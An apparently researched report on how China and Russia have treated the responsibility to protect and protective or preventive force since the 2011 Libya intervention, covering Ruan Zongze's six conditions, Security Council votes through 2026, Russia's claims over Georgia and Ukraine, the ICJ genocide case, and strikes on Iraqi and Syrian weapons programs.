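**Exhaustion of peaceful means.** Ruan would permit force only after "all diplomatic and political means of settlement have been exhausted". The commission required states to explore every non-military option, but not to try those they had reasonable grounds to believe would fail. Ruan concedes that diplomacy is usually slow but argues that its results last longer. In a shorter article, Garwood-Gowers warns that a strict sequence of measures could prevent a timely response to an emergency. This was also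 the main Western complaint about Brazil's letter.

Ruan wrote that the purpose of force should be to prevent or relieve a humanitarian disaster, and explicitly excluded overthrowing a government. The commission had also said that overthrowing a regime was not in itself a legitimate objective. But it added that disabling a regime's capacity to harm its own people might be essential to protecting them, and that the steps needed would vary from case to case. Ruan left out this qualification, which could cover most of NATO's campaign. Brazil's letter mentioned regime change as a concern but did not list a ban on it. Ruan's June version also forbade interveners to create a greater humanitarian disaster, which is close to Brazil's rule on harm.

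**Duty to rebuild.** Ruan wrote that a country should receive sustained support after an intervention and not be left "in a mess". In June he said the interveners should be responsible for reconstruction. The commission had proposed a responsibility to rebuild, but the 2005 Summit left it out of R2P and Brazil did not include it in its conditions. Garwood-Gowers is unsure whether China wanted to revive that responsibility or only to stress economic development after wars. The duty would make intervention more expensive and so, presumably, less common. It also conflicts somewhat with Ruan's insistence on neutrality, because states that help rebuild a country tend to influence who governs it.

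**Supervision.** Ruan proposed that the UN monitor and evaluate an intervention and hold those who carried it out accountable. Brazil made a similar demand but gave the task to the Security Council, whereas Ruan wrote only of "the UN" and did not explain how the monitoring would work. The commission's criteria contain no real counterpart.

Ruan left out two important conditions, a threshold for how serious a crisis must be and Brazil's time limit. The commission had set its threshold at large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or likely. All six of Ruan's elements restrict intervention or make it more burdensome, and none indicates when the Council should act. Even so, the list was a departure for China, which in 2005 had called general criteria for the use of force unrealistic.

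### Would the Libya mandate have met Ruan's conditions?

Ruan wrote these conditions in response to Resolution 1973, so the resolution is the obvious test of them. Its wording meets the conditions better than the war that followed did.

| Ruan's condition | Resolution 1973 as adopted | The campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Protect civilians, not a faction | Met; it covered civilians on either side | Not met; NATO states armed and advised the rebels |
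| Security Council authority | Met | Met at first, doubtful by September |
| Peaceful means exhausted | Not met | Not met; nobody tested the April ceasefire offer |
| No overthrow of the government | Unclear; the text did not mention it | Not met |
| Support for rebuilding | Not met | Mostly not met |
| Supervision and accountability | Not met; states only had to report | Partly met, by a UN inquiry into some air strikes |

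The vote on Libya clearly failed Ruan's condition on peaceful means. On 17 March the sanctions were 19 days old, the African Union's mediators had not yet reached Tripoli, and Russia had just proposed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. The commission's version of last resort would probably have allowed the vote, because Council members had reason to think that talks would not stop the advance on Benghazi in time. Ruan's version would have required them to wait, and if Gaddafi's troops had then carried out a massacre, the other five conditions would not have mattered.

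China did not apply the rule this strictly when it voted. It abstained and let the resolution pass, and Li Baodong told the Council after the vote that China always opposed force before peaceful means were exhausted. Either China treated exhausting peaceful means as a strong preference that regional opinion could outweigh, or Ruan was proposing a rule that would have required China to vote differently.

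If the Council had been willing to overlook the condition on peaceful means, the bans on overthrowing the government and taking sides could have changed the war. A sentence ruling out regime change would have made it harder for Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy to write that NATO must continue while Gaddafi remained in power. But somebody would still have had to decide whether a strike on a headquarters in Tripoli protected people in Misrata or helped to bring down the government. If the Council had to decide, the United States, Britain and France could have vetoed an unfavourable ruling. Brazil's time limit would have worked better, because China or Russia could have blocked a renewal.

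Another reason the duty to rebuild would have been hard to enforce is that an outside state can't do much rebuilding if the new government does not want it. Ruan wrote that Libya had more than 5,000 armed groups beyond government control by March 2012, but by Fox's account the new authorities never took up Britain's offer to help control them.

### Did the proposal speak for China?

Ruan urged China, as a permanent member of the Council, to advocate responsible protection, which suggests it was not yet doing so. Garwood-Gowers calls the concept "semi-official". The government has not formally adopted it, but he sees signs of official endorsement and thinks it accurately represents China's position. The think tank's ties to the foreign ministry support his view. So does *China, Responsibility to Protect, and the Case of Syria* (Gegout and Suzuki, 2020), which argues that departing from political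 orthodoxy is risky in a one-party state, so Ruan's ideas had probably circulated among the elite before he published them. Gegout and Suzuki also take their publication in English as a sign that China wanted foreigners to see it as a responsible power. None of this commits China to voting for an intervention that meets the six conditions.

Garwood-Gowers considers the proposal a more restrictive repackaging of older ideas. He thinks parts of it are too narrow to guide actual decisions and need refining. He values it mainly for what it reveals about Chinese policy, including that China chose to shape R2P after Libya instead of abandoning it.

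Scholars disagree about what China was shaping R2P into. Foot, in *Beijing's Official Perspectives on R2P*, argues that China could not block R2P entirely and so worked to make it less threatening. Chinese diplomats concentrate on a government's own duty to protect its people and on outside help it has requested. In 2015 China's representative wanted the UN to follow "the principle of national ownership and leadership". In 2018 another said the countries concerned were responsible for identifying their weaknesses and dealing with the root causes of conflict. On this view, atrocities mostly happen because a state is too weak or too poor to prevent them, and the remedy is to strengthen it. Strengthening the state does little to help people whose government is killing them on purpose. Foot adds that China has tied the Council's response to atrocities to the consent of the state, or at least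 the support of regional organisations.

Gegout and Suzuki find China's position more ambiguous. They point out that responsible protection allows force as a last resort. It also does not require the target government's consent, which makes Ruan's list more permissive on this point than the diplomacy Foot describes. They also think China takes a legalistic view of consent. In Darfur it helped to obtain the Sudanese president's reluctant agreement to a peacekeeping mission, and it did not seem to mind much that he had been pressured. Qu Xing, a colleague of Ruan's, wrote in 2012 that China would have "no difficulty" endorsing a transfer of power in Syria if the Arab League reached agreement with all the parties, a condition that would still have given Assad a veto.

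The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Gegout and Suzuki mostly describe China's attitude to humanitarian crises in general. They show that China supported aid deliveries and the removal of chemical weapons in Syria, and accepted the suffering there as an international concern. But none of those measures used force against the Syrian government, and Gegout and Suzuki also report that in 2012, 2014 and 2017 China vetoed drafts on Syria that invoked Chapter VII. Foot's reading is more convincing on the use of force without a government's consent. Ruan's article leaves that possibility open, but China's government never adopted the article's proposal, so Chinese diplomats' statements to the UN are better evidence of policy.

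### Russia's conditions

Russia does not appear to have offered a comparable text. Its basic condition was that the Council authorise the force. In September 2013, when the United States was considering strikes on Syria, Putin wrote in The New York Times that force is lawful only in self-defence or by decision of the Council, and that any other use would be aggression. The 2013 version of Russia's Foreign Policy Concept, a doctrine approved by the president, called it unacceptable for states to use R2P as a pretext for interventions that undermine sovereign equality. The 2016 version repeated the objection.

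In an article before Russia's presidential election of March 2012, Putin accepted that crimes against humanity deserve international punishment. But he called it demagogy to protect human rights selectively from abroad while violating the same people's rights, including their right to life.

Russia made more specific demands about particular resolutions. Before the Libya vote, Churkin wanted to know who would enforce the resolution, how, and within what limits. On Syria, Russia wanted the text to rule out military intervention and to place demands on the armed opposition as well as the government. Ruan reported in March 2012 that Russia was also insisting on an investigation of NATO's actions in Libya and punishment for anyone found guilty. These demands largely overlap with Ruan's list, but Russia raised them as objections to particular drafts and did not promise to accept a resolution that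 met them.

Russia may have seen little to gain from a general text setting conditions for the use of force. Such conditions restrain interveners, but interveners can also cite them to justify force once they can claim to have met them all. A state with a veto can block any proposal it dislikes without explaining in advance what would satisfy it. Russia had also been content with the 2005 wording before Libya, and it kept to that wording afterwards.

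### R2P in the General Assembly

China also tried to limit the attention R2P received at the UN. According to Foot, it wanted General Assembly discussions to remain informal, against the view of the majority, because a formal annual debate would give the idea more legitimacy. The Assembly held informal dialogues from 2010 to 2017, but it held formal debates in 2018 and 2019 and has held one every year since 2021.

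The latest General Assembly meeting on the responsibility to protect (R2P) took place on 6 July 2026. Russia spoke and China did not, according to the list of participants in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Most speakers supported R2P. The United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (2026) reports that several delegates objected that developed countries had used R2P as a weapon against developing ones. Of these, it names only Cuba's delegate, who complained that there were still no clear criteria for who decides when R2P applies. Neither account reports what Russia's delegate argued.

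Many states besides China, Russia and their friends now complain that protection is selective. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory as a test of whether governments apply R2P consistently. Many of these states wanted R2P applied more evenly, whereas China wants to contain it.

Some delegates also discussed AI, mostly as a tool for committing or inciting atrocities. South Korea's representative wanted the UN to adapt its early warning systems to such technologies. The representative also asked states to keep R2P "firmly confined" to the four crimes named in 2005, according to the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). Switzerland warned that new military technologies must not become an excuse to interpret existing law more loosely. Neither account of the debate mentions a proposal to treat a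 country's development of AI as grounds for protective force.

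## When have China and Russia accepted or claimed protective force since 2011?

China and Russia kept voting for force to protect people after aircraft began bombing Gaddafi's army in Libya. On 30 March 2011, eleven days into the bombing, both voted for a resolution that let UN peacekeepers in Côte d'Ivoire fire on Laurent Gbagbo's heavy weapons. They supported three more missions by the end of 2013 and have let others pass since. Russia also claimed to be protecting people when it sent its army into Georgia in 2008 and later into Ukraine.

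### The votes

Routine renewals of peacekeeping missions aside, these are the Council's main decisions of this kind since Resolution 1973:

| Resolution | Mandate | Position of the local authorities | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, 1975, March 2011 | UN peacekeepers to protect civilians, including from heavy weapons | The president recognised by the UN agreed; his rival, who held the palace, did not | For | For |
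| Mali, 2085, December 2012 | African-led force to help retake the north | Requested it | For | For |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2098, March 2013 | UN brigade to attack armed groups | Agreed | For | For |
| Central African Republic, 2127, December 2013 | African and French troops to protect civilians and restore order | Requested it | For | For |
| South Sudan, 2304, August 2016 | Regional force of 4,000 to protect civilians in the capital | Objected at the vote, accepted later | Abstained | Abstained |
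| Haiti, 2699, October 2023 | Kenyan-led mission to support the police | Requested it | Abstained | Abstained |
| Haiti, 2793, September 2025 | Larger force that can fight gangs on its own | Supported it | Abstained | Abstained |
| Gaza, 2803, November 2025 | International force to secure and demilitarise the territory | The Palestinian Authority and Israel accepted it; Hamas did not | Abstained | Abstained |

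Côte d'Ivoire is the closest of these cases to Libya. The UN certified that Laurent Gbagbo had lost the November 2010 presidential election to Alassane Ouattara, but Gbagbo kept the palace and much of the army and told the peacekeepers to leave. Resolution 1975 urged him to step aside. On 4 April UN and French helicopters fired on his bases, and a week later Ouattara's fighters captured him. Li Baodong had said at the vote that peacekeepers should stay neutral, and Lavrov later questioned whether the strikes were legal. But China and Russia had both voted for the resolution, and they could say that the country's lawful president wanted the UN there, since African organisations as well as the UN recognised Ouattara.

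Consent was simpler in the next three cases. Mali's government wanted help against Islamist groups that had seized the north, and Congo's against rebels in the east. Unlike the Libya resolution, the Mali resolution also required the Council to be satisfied with the military plan before any offensive began. French troops went in at Mali's request in January 2013, before that had happened. Russia did not try to stop them, though Lavrov remarked that France was now fighting people it had armed in Libya. China, which had mostly sent engineers and medics to UN missions, contributed soldiers to guard a UN headquarters in Mali.

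Host-government consent alone does not easily explain how China and Russia voted on South Sudan. After fighting in the capital, Juba, killed hundreds of people in July 2016, the region's governments asked for a protection force. South Sudan's delegate told the Council that his government had not agreed to the resolution. China and Russia also objected to the lack of consent, but they abstained instead of vetoing the resolution. They may have thought little was at stake, since the force could hardly deploy without the government's cooperation.

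### What they said about Haiti and Gaza

China and Russia let the Security Council create a Kenyan-led mission in Haiti in 2023 and voted to renew it in 2024. By 2025 the mission had still not reached its planned size, and armed gangs controlled most of the capital. The Council then approved a proposal by the United States and Panama to replace it with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people, which could "neutralize, isolate and deter" gangs with or without the Haitian police, according to UN Press' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025). Haiti's delegate called the decision a turning point.

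In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *10009th meeting* (2025), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, complains that the sponsors wanted a "blank check". He says they never properly explained who would serve in the force, when it could shoot, how it would avoid killing civilians or who would supervise it. He adds that China has always been cautious about Chapter VII mandates. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objects to a "virtually unrestricted mandate" to use force against anyone the "vague term 'gangs'" might cover. Churkin had asked much the same questions before the vote on Libya.

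China and Russia may have wanted answers about the Haiti force, or an excuse not to support it. Security Council Report (2025) notes that both asked early on about its chain of command, rules of engagement and cost, but apparently did not engage directly with the draft text. They proposed extending the old mission for a while to allow more discussion. Pakistan, which also abstained, raised similar doubts about the rules of engagement while insisting that it supported Haiti, so the complaint was not just a Chinese and Russian pretext. But China and Russia had both voted in 2013 for a brigade to "neutralize" armed groups in Congo. They may have treated Haiti differently because a group of contributing states was to direct the force there, whereas the Congo brigade was under UN command.

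Fu also criticised the United States for failing to pay its UN dues and for the American guns that reach Haitian gangs. Nebenzia pointed to the American forces then gathering off Venezuela. He feared that Washington would find a "creative" way to link them to Haiti, and so use a mandate given for one purpose to serve another.

An American-drafted resolution on Gaza followed seven weeks later. It endorsed Donald Trump's plan to end the war there and authorised an international force alongside a Board of Peace, a transitional administration that Trump would lead. In the record of the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025), Fu called the resolution "vague and unclear" about the structure and powers of both bodies. Nebenzia called it "a pig in a poke" and thought the force's power to disarm Palestinian groups went beyond peacekeeping and could make it a party to the conflict.

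Several states that voted for the resolution, including Denmark and Pakistan, also wanted more clarity about the Board and the force. The criticism was fair, though Fu overstated one part of it. He said the only oversight would be annual written reports, but the resolution asked for a report every six months, according to UN Press' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025).

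Unlike Resolution 1973, both resolutions set an end date. The Haiti mandate was for 12 months, and the Gaza mandate runs to 31 December 2027. Brazil had asked for such limits after Libya. China and Russia had their first chance to veto a renewal on 29 September 2026, when the Council voted on extending the Haiti force. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026) reports that China, Russia and Pakistan abstained again and the Council extended the mission by six months.

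Haiti's delegation had supported the extension and asked for more resources, according to Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU prorrogó seis meses la misión* (2026). China's delegate said the question had always been how to support Haiti, not whether to. China and Russia sometimes disagreed on how. Two weeks later, China voted to renew the sanctions on Haiti and Russia was the only member to abstain, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026).

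### Does consent explain the votes?

China and Russia both cited local wishes as their reason for not blocking the two texts in 2025. On Haiti, Nebenzia called the views of the Haitian authorities and their neighbours the "decisive factor". Fu cited the Secretary-General and the countries of the region but did not mention the Haitian government's request, perhaps because he had just said Haiti had no legitimate government. On Gaza, both ambassadors cited the position of the Palestinians and of states in the region.

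Russia had drafted its own Gaza resolution but chose not to submit it. According to PassBlue's *The UN Security Council Accepts US Plan for Gaza With Wariness* (2025), the draft ignored the Board of Peace and asked the Secretary-General to advise on the nature and make-up of a stabilisation force. So Russia was apparently willing to discuss foreign troops in Gaza, but did not want Washington to control them.

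A host government's consent therefore seems to be enough to avoid a veto, but not always enough to get China and Russia to vote in favour. Both did so in 2012 and 2013, but since then they have mostly abstained on new missions, even when the government concerned was pleading for help. Their relations with the West had become much worse, and the 2025 resolutions left control to bodies outside the UN that the United States had helped to design. Haiti's recognition of Taiwan may also have made China more reluctant, although China voted to renew the earlier mission there in 2024.

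The opposite case, in which a functioning government objects, arose in April 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf, to most shipping. Bahrain proposed a draft resolution on behalf of the Gulf states that encouraged countries to coordinate defensive efforts to protect ships. The sponsors had already dropped the explicit authority to use force that Gulf governments wanted, according to AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). China and Russia still vetoed the draft. The United Nations recorded eleven votes in favour and abstentions by Colombia and Pakistan.

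The vetoed draft was about protecting ships, not a population from its own rulers, but both ambassadors cited Libya. In *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC Vote*, Nebenzia recalled the "distorted" Resolution 1973 and said it had exhausted Russia's trust in states that use noble pretexts and vague language to promote force. He argued that states could read the draft as permission to fight even without a reference to Chapter VII, and objected that it lacked the consent of the coastal states. In *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN*, Fu (2026) said the Council had "lessons to learn" from Libya and the Red Sea and must not license the use of force.

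The veto fits the pattern, but China and Russia may simply have been backing a partner that was at war with the United States. The veto also shows that they do not accept regional support as a substitute for the target's consent. The Gulf states wanted this resolution, and the Arab League wanted the one on Syria in February 2012, but China and Russia vetoed both.

Since Libya, the Council has not authorised outside states to wage war on a government that the UN recognises. This is consistent with the government's consent being the dividing line between force that China and Russia accept and force that they oppose, but adopted resolutions make that line look clearer than it is. Sponsors rarely table drafts that they expect China or Russia to veto, and the sponsors of Bahrain's draft weakened it before the vote. Nobody knows how China and Russia would have voted after 2011 on another protective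 war against a government without allies whose neighbours all wanted it gone, as was roughly the case with Gaddafi's.

### Russia's own protective claims

Russia has been less strict about consent near its own borders. On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgia's army attacked Tskhinvali, the main town of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russian forces drove the Georgian troops out and advanced well into the rest of Georgia. Russia formally told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence because Georgian fire had killed Russian peacekeepers in the region. But its leaders also accused Georgia of genocide and said they had to protect Russian citizens. Many South Ossetians had become citizens after Russia handed out passports there. Lavrov told the BBC that Russia's constitution also contained a responsibility to protect, and that people usually applied the term to African countries,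 but South Ossetia bordered Russia.

This differed from the R2P that Russia had accepted in 2005, which left decisions on using force in other countries to the Council. In 2009 an inquiry for the European Union, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, found that Georgia's shelling of Tskhinvali was unlawful and that Russia had the right to defend its peacekeepers. But it also found that much of what Russia did afterwards went far beyond defence. It rejected the genocide allegation. Russian officials had at first said that about 2,000 civilians were dead, but Russian investigators later counted 162. The inquiry also said that Russia could hardly invoke humanitarian intervention after consistently rejecting it over Kosovo.

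In Crimea, Russia claimed both that it was protecting people and that it had been invited to intervene. On 1 March 2014 Putin asked the upper house of parliament to let him use troops in Ukraine, citing a threat to Russian citizens, "compatriots" and military personnel. Two days later Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, showed the Security Council a letter from Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who had fled Kyiv, asking for Russian forces to restore order. Putin told reporters that if he used force, it would be a humanitarian mission. The UN human rights office found in April that attacks on ethnic Russians had been neither systematic nor widespread. By then Russia had annexed Crimea, and Putin was justifying the annexation mainly by a referendum held under Russian military control and the precedent of Kosovo's independence.

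Yanukovych's letter resembles Ouattara's consent in Côte d'Ivoire, since both men claimed to be the lawful president without controlling the capital. But the UN had certified Ouattara's election, and the Council had authorised the force that helped him. Ukraine's parliament had voted to remove Yanukovych, and no international body had asked anyone to reinstate him. If a letter from any ousted leader were enough to justify force, requiring consent would protect governments much less than China and Russia say it should.

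Russia made its largest claim to be using protective force in 2022. On 21 February it recognised two separatist "people's republics" in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and on 24 February Putin announced an invasion. He said its purpose was to protect people whom the Ukrainian government had subjected to abuse and genocide for eight years. He also cited Article 51 and the separatists' request for help. In the same speech he complained that the West had distorted the Council's decisions on Libya and ruined the country.

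UN monitors counted at least 3,400 civilian deaths in Donbas between 2014 and the end of 2021, on both sides of the front line, but only 25 of them in 2021. Genocide means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group at least in part, and those figures don't suggest anything like it. Even if they had, Russia had always said that a finding of genocide entitled the Security Council to act, not a neighbour on its own.

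In all three cases, Russian leaders used protective language in speeches, but their legal arguments relied mainly on self-defence or an invitation. This let Russia keep denying that humanitarian intervention was lawful. It also made Russia's claims hard to challenge in court, as Ukraine found.

### The genocide case at the International Court of Justice

Two days after the invasion began, Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Russia had not agreed to let the Court judge its use of force in general. But both states belong to the 1948 Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty.

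Ukraine asked the Court to declare that it had not committed genocide. This was unusual, because most states that sue under the Genocide Convention accuse the other side of genocide. Ukraine also argued that Russia had abused the Convention by using a false allegation of genocide to justify its invasion, and that the Convention therefore gave Ukraine a right not to be attacked on that basis.

Russia stayed away from the first hearing but sent the judges a letter. It argued that the Court had no jurisdiction and that its legal basis for the war was self-defence under the UN Charter, not the Genocide Convention. The government had told its own people, however, that it was stopping a genocide.

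On 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately. The order was provisional, meant to protect Ukraine's claimed rights until the case was over. The judges had seen no evidence to substantiate the allegation of genocide, and they doubted that the Convention allowed one state to use force unilaterally on another's territory to prevent or punish an alleged genocide. The Russian and Chinese judges voted against the order, and Russia ignored it.

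The Court ruled mostly for Russia on 2 February 2024. It held that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the invasion or about Russia's recognition of the two republics. It reasoned that a state that alleges genocide in bad faith and uses force on that pretext may well break other rules, but does not by doing so break the Convention's duties to prevent and punish genocide. The Court let Ukraine continue with only one claim, which asked it to declare that there was no credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas.

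This decision concerned which court could hear the matter. The judges did not find the invasion lawful, and they repeated their earlier view that a state trying to prevent genocide must stay within the limits of international law. But an invaded state that wants a binding ruling on the invader's pretext of protecting people still needs another treaty that lets it bring the case, and usually there isn't one.

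Russia then filed counter-claims accusing Ukraine of genocide, and in December 2025 the Court agreed to hear them. The case was still pending in October 2026. Russia will have to produce evidence for the allegation, which it avoided doing in 2022. Even if the counter-claims succeeded, the judgment would not make the invasion lawful.

### China's reaction and its own record

As far as is known, China has never endorsed any of these claims, but it has not condemned Russia for making them. In 2008 it expressed concern when Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, Georgia's other breakaway region, and it has not recognised them. In March 2014 it abstained when Russia vetoed a Council draft declaring the Crimean referendum invalid. It abstained again in February 2022, on the draft deploring the invasion. Chinese officials talked about Russia's security concerns and avoided the word "invasion",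 but they also said that respect for sovereignty applied to Ukraine.

China was still avoiding the question in February 2025, when it voted for an American resolution that called for a swift end to the war without saying who had started it. In *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN*, Fu (2025) said China's votes that day reflected its "consistent principles" on Ukraine.

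Chinese judge Xue Hanqin's vote at the International Court of Justice is weak evidence of her government's view, since judges sit as individuals. She also had a respectable argument, that Ukraine's real complaint was about the use of force and fell outside the Convention. Most of her colleagues decided something close to this two years later.

China does not appear to have made a protective claim in this period. It sent warships to help evacuate its citizens from Libya in 2011 and Yemen in 2015, but it did not fight to get them out. Its 2015 counter-terrorism law lets its forces operate abroad if the country concerned agrees. Its threat to use force against Taiwan is not a protective claim either. China bases that threat on sovereignty over what it considers its own territory, so it could invade the island without giving up its rule against intervention.

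### Selective principle or opposition to the West?

One way to read this record is that both states believe force inside a country needs its government's consent, or at least the Council's authority, but drop this principle when their interests are strong enough. This reading fits China fairly well. It explains China's yes votes on Mali and Congo, its abstention on South Sudan and its refusal to recognise Russia's conquests. It is less able to explain China's vote on Haiti, where the government had asked for help, the region agreed and the Council was in charge. If China cared mainly about consent, it might have voted yes, unless it also cared a good deal about who commands the troops.

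The principle of consent explains Russia's conduct much less well. If Russia holds it at all, it does not seem to apply it to its neighbours. In 2022 Russia clearly broke the principle by invading Ukraine, a functioning state whose government it had recognised. It acted without the Council's authorisation, on an allegation it declined to defend at the first court hearing.

The other reading, that China and Russia oppose the Western use of force and cite consent because it is convenient, explains only part of their record. It easily explains Hormuz and Russia's indifference to its own rules. It does not explain why both voted to let French troops fight in the Central African Republic, or why neither vetoed the resolution that allowed Trump to run a transitional administration in Gaza backed by a military force. It also does not explain why China withheld its support from wars that Russia,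 its most important partner against the West, justified as protective.

The first reading fits China better, though China will rarely sacrifice much to defend the principle when Russia breaks it. The second is closer for Russia, but Russia also wants for itself the freedom it denies to Western states. Russia will usually still drop its objections when the government concerned and its neighbours ask it to, at least in places like Haiti where it has little to lose.

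## How have they answered attacks on weapons programs said to endanger others?

The governments that bombed Libya said they were protecting Libyans from their own ruler, whereas a government that bombs another state's weapons program usually says it is protecting its own people, or everyone, from future harm. China and Russia have condemned nearly all attacks of this second kind in Iraq, Syria and Iran. But they have also voted for sanctions and inspections against some of the same programs, so they accept that a weapons program can endanger others.

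### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed several Iraqis and a French engineer. Israel told the UN Security Council that it had exercised its "inherent and natural right of self-defense" under Article 51, according to the record of the Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981).

But Iraq had not carried out the armed attack that Article 51 requires. Some lawyers think older customary law also lets a state strike when an attack is imminent. They rely on the case of the Caroline, a ship that British forces destroyed on American territory in 1837 because it was helping rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu,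 told the Council that Israel failed this test because its prime minister and its air force commander had described months of planning and rehearsal.

Israel could reply that Webster's test makes little sense for nuclear weapons, since a state that waits until a nuclear attack is imminent may have waited too long. Ireland's ambassador gave the best answer in the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). He said Israel was predicting that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years and then use it, and was claiming a right to bomb Iraq now based on those predictions. Such a right would allow self-defence "against all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed". It would also entitle Iraq to bomb Israel, which many governments believed already had nuclear weapons.

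The Soviet ambassador, Oleg Troyanovsky, called the raid "a direct act of aggression". He said the doctrine of preventive war was familiar from the 1930s, when another state had used it until that state collapsed under the weight of its own crimes. He noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whereas Israel had done neither. But he also demanded mandatory sanctions on Israel and spent much of his speech attacking American policy in the Middle East, so it is hard to tell how much of his response was about preventive war and how much was about the Cold War.

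The IAEA had last inspected the site in January, and its head, Sigvard Eklund, said the agency had found no breach of the treaty. France's ambassador added that Iraq could not have used the reactor to make plutonium for weapons without irradiating several tonnes of material, which inspectors would have noticed. France had sold Iraq the reactor, so it had an interest in defending it. Inspections looked less reliable after the Gulf War in 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons program. Historians still disagree about whether Israel's raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Iraq into hiding its work.

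All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 487 on 19 June, according to the voting record in the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* (1981). The text published by the United Nations strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". The resolution called on Israel not to repeat the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, Palquest notes, but it imposed no sanctions.

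China, the Soviet Union and the United States all voted for the resolution, so the vote is little evidence of how Chinese and Soviet views differed from American ones. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave a narrower reason than Ireland's, saying Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. That reasoning might allow a state to strike once it had exhausted those means, a position neither Ireland nor the Soviet Union had accepted.

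The Council did not condemn Israel's next such raid, which in September 2007 destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria denied having a reactor and Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, so China and Russia had little to defend at the Council. The lack of a vote is weak evidence that either approved. In 2011 both voted against the IAEA's decision to report Syria to the Security Council over the site.

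### Removing Syria's chemical weapons

China and Russia were willing to act against a dangerous weapons program when the government that had it agreed. After an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013, the United States prepared to bomb Syrian government targets. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan in mid-September. Syria also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them.

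On 27 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to carry out the plan under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Council found that the use of chemical weapons anywhere threatens international peace and security. It also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used such weapons. But it would have needed another resolution to impose them, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, stressed at the time that Resolution 2118 did not automatically authorize force.

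Syria had consented, but under the threat of American bombing. Russia had called that threat illegal and then helped turn it into an agreement. Evidently neither Russia nor China thought outside pressure made Syria's consent worthless.

By the middle of 2014 Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and chlorine attacks continued. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found the government responsible for several of them. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on people and companies linked to the attacks, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. In November Russia also vetoed an extension of the joint investigation.

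The February 2017 veto is the best test of what China and Russia meant in 2013, when the Security Council promised measures under Chapter VII if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. The Council's own investigators had since found that Syria's government had used them, and the vetoed resolution would have imposed only sanctions. China and Russia said the evidence was not good enough, but it came from an inquiry they had both voted to create.

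### The strikes on Syria in April 2018

On 7 April 2018 an apparent chemical attack in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, reportedly killed more than 40 civilians and injured hundreds. Two days later Russia told the Council that the attack had not happened and was a provocation to justify military intervention (Security Council Report, 2018). On 10 April the Council failed to adopt any of three drafts about investigating the attack. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have created a new body to identify the culprits, and China abstained.

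Four days later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at Syria's chemical weapons program, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails in UN Bid to Condemn Western Strikes on Syria* (2018). The missiles hit a research centre in Damascus and two sites near Homs. The three governments gave rather different justifications. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said the allies had acted to deter future attacks, and called the strikes "justified, legitimate and proportionate". France's ambassador stressed that Syria had broken the chemical weapons treaty and the Council's own resolutions.

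Only Britain offered a full legal theory. In the UK government's *Syria action* (2018), it claimed that international law exceptionally permits a state to use force to relieve overwhelming humanitarian suffering, if it meets three conditions:

- There is convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme and large-scale distress that needs urgent relief.
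- It is objectively clear that there is no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
- The force is necessary and proportionate, and strictly limited in time and scope to relieving the suffering.

The document then argued that Britain had met them. More than 400,000 people had died in the war, and the Syrian government had used chemical weapons repeatedly since 2013. Russia had blocked the Council, and neither sanctions nor an American missile strike on a Syrian airbase in April 2017 had stopped the attacks. The new strikes targeted only the chemical weapons program. The UK government's *Syria action* said separately that they were "not about regime change or intervening in a civil war".

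The UK government had already published a version of this test in August 2013, for use if the Council was blocked, but the House of Commons voted against taking part in strikes that time. In 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May told MPs that Britain had relied on the same criteria over Kosovo (UK government, *PM statement on Syria*, 2018).

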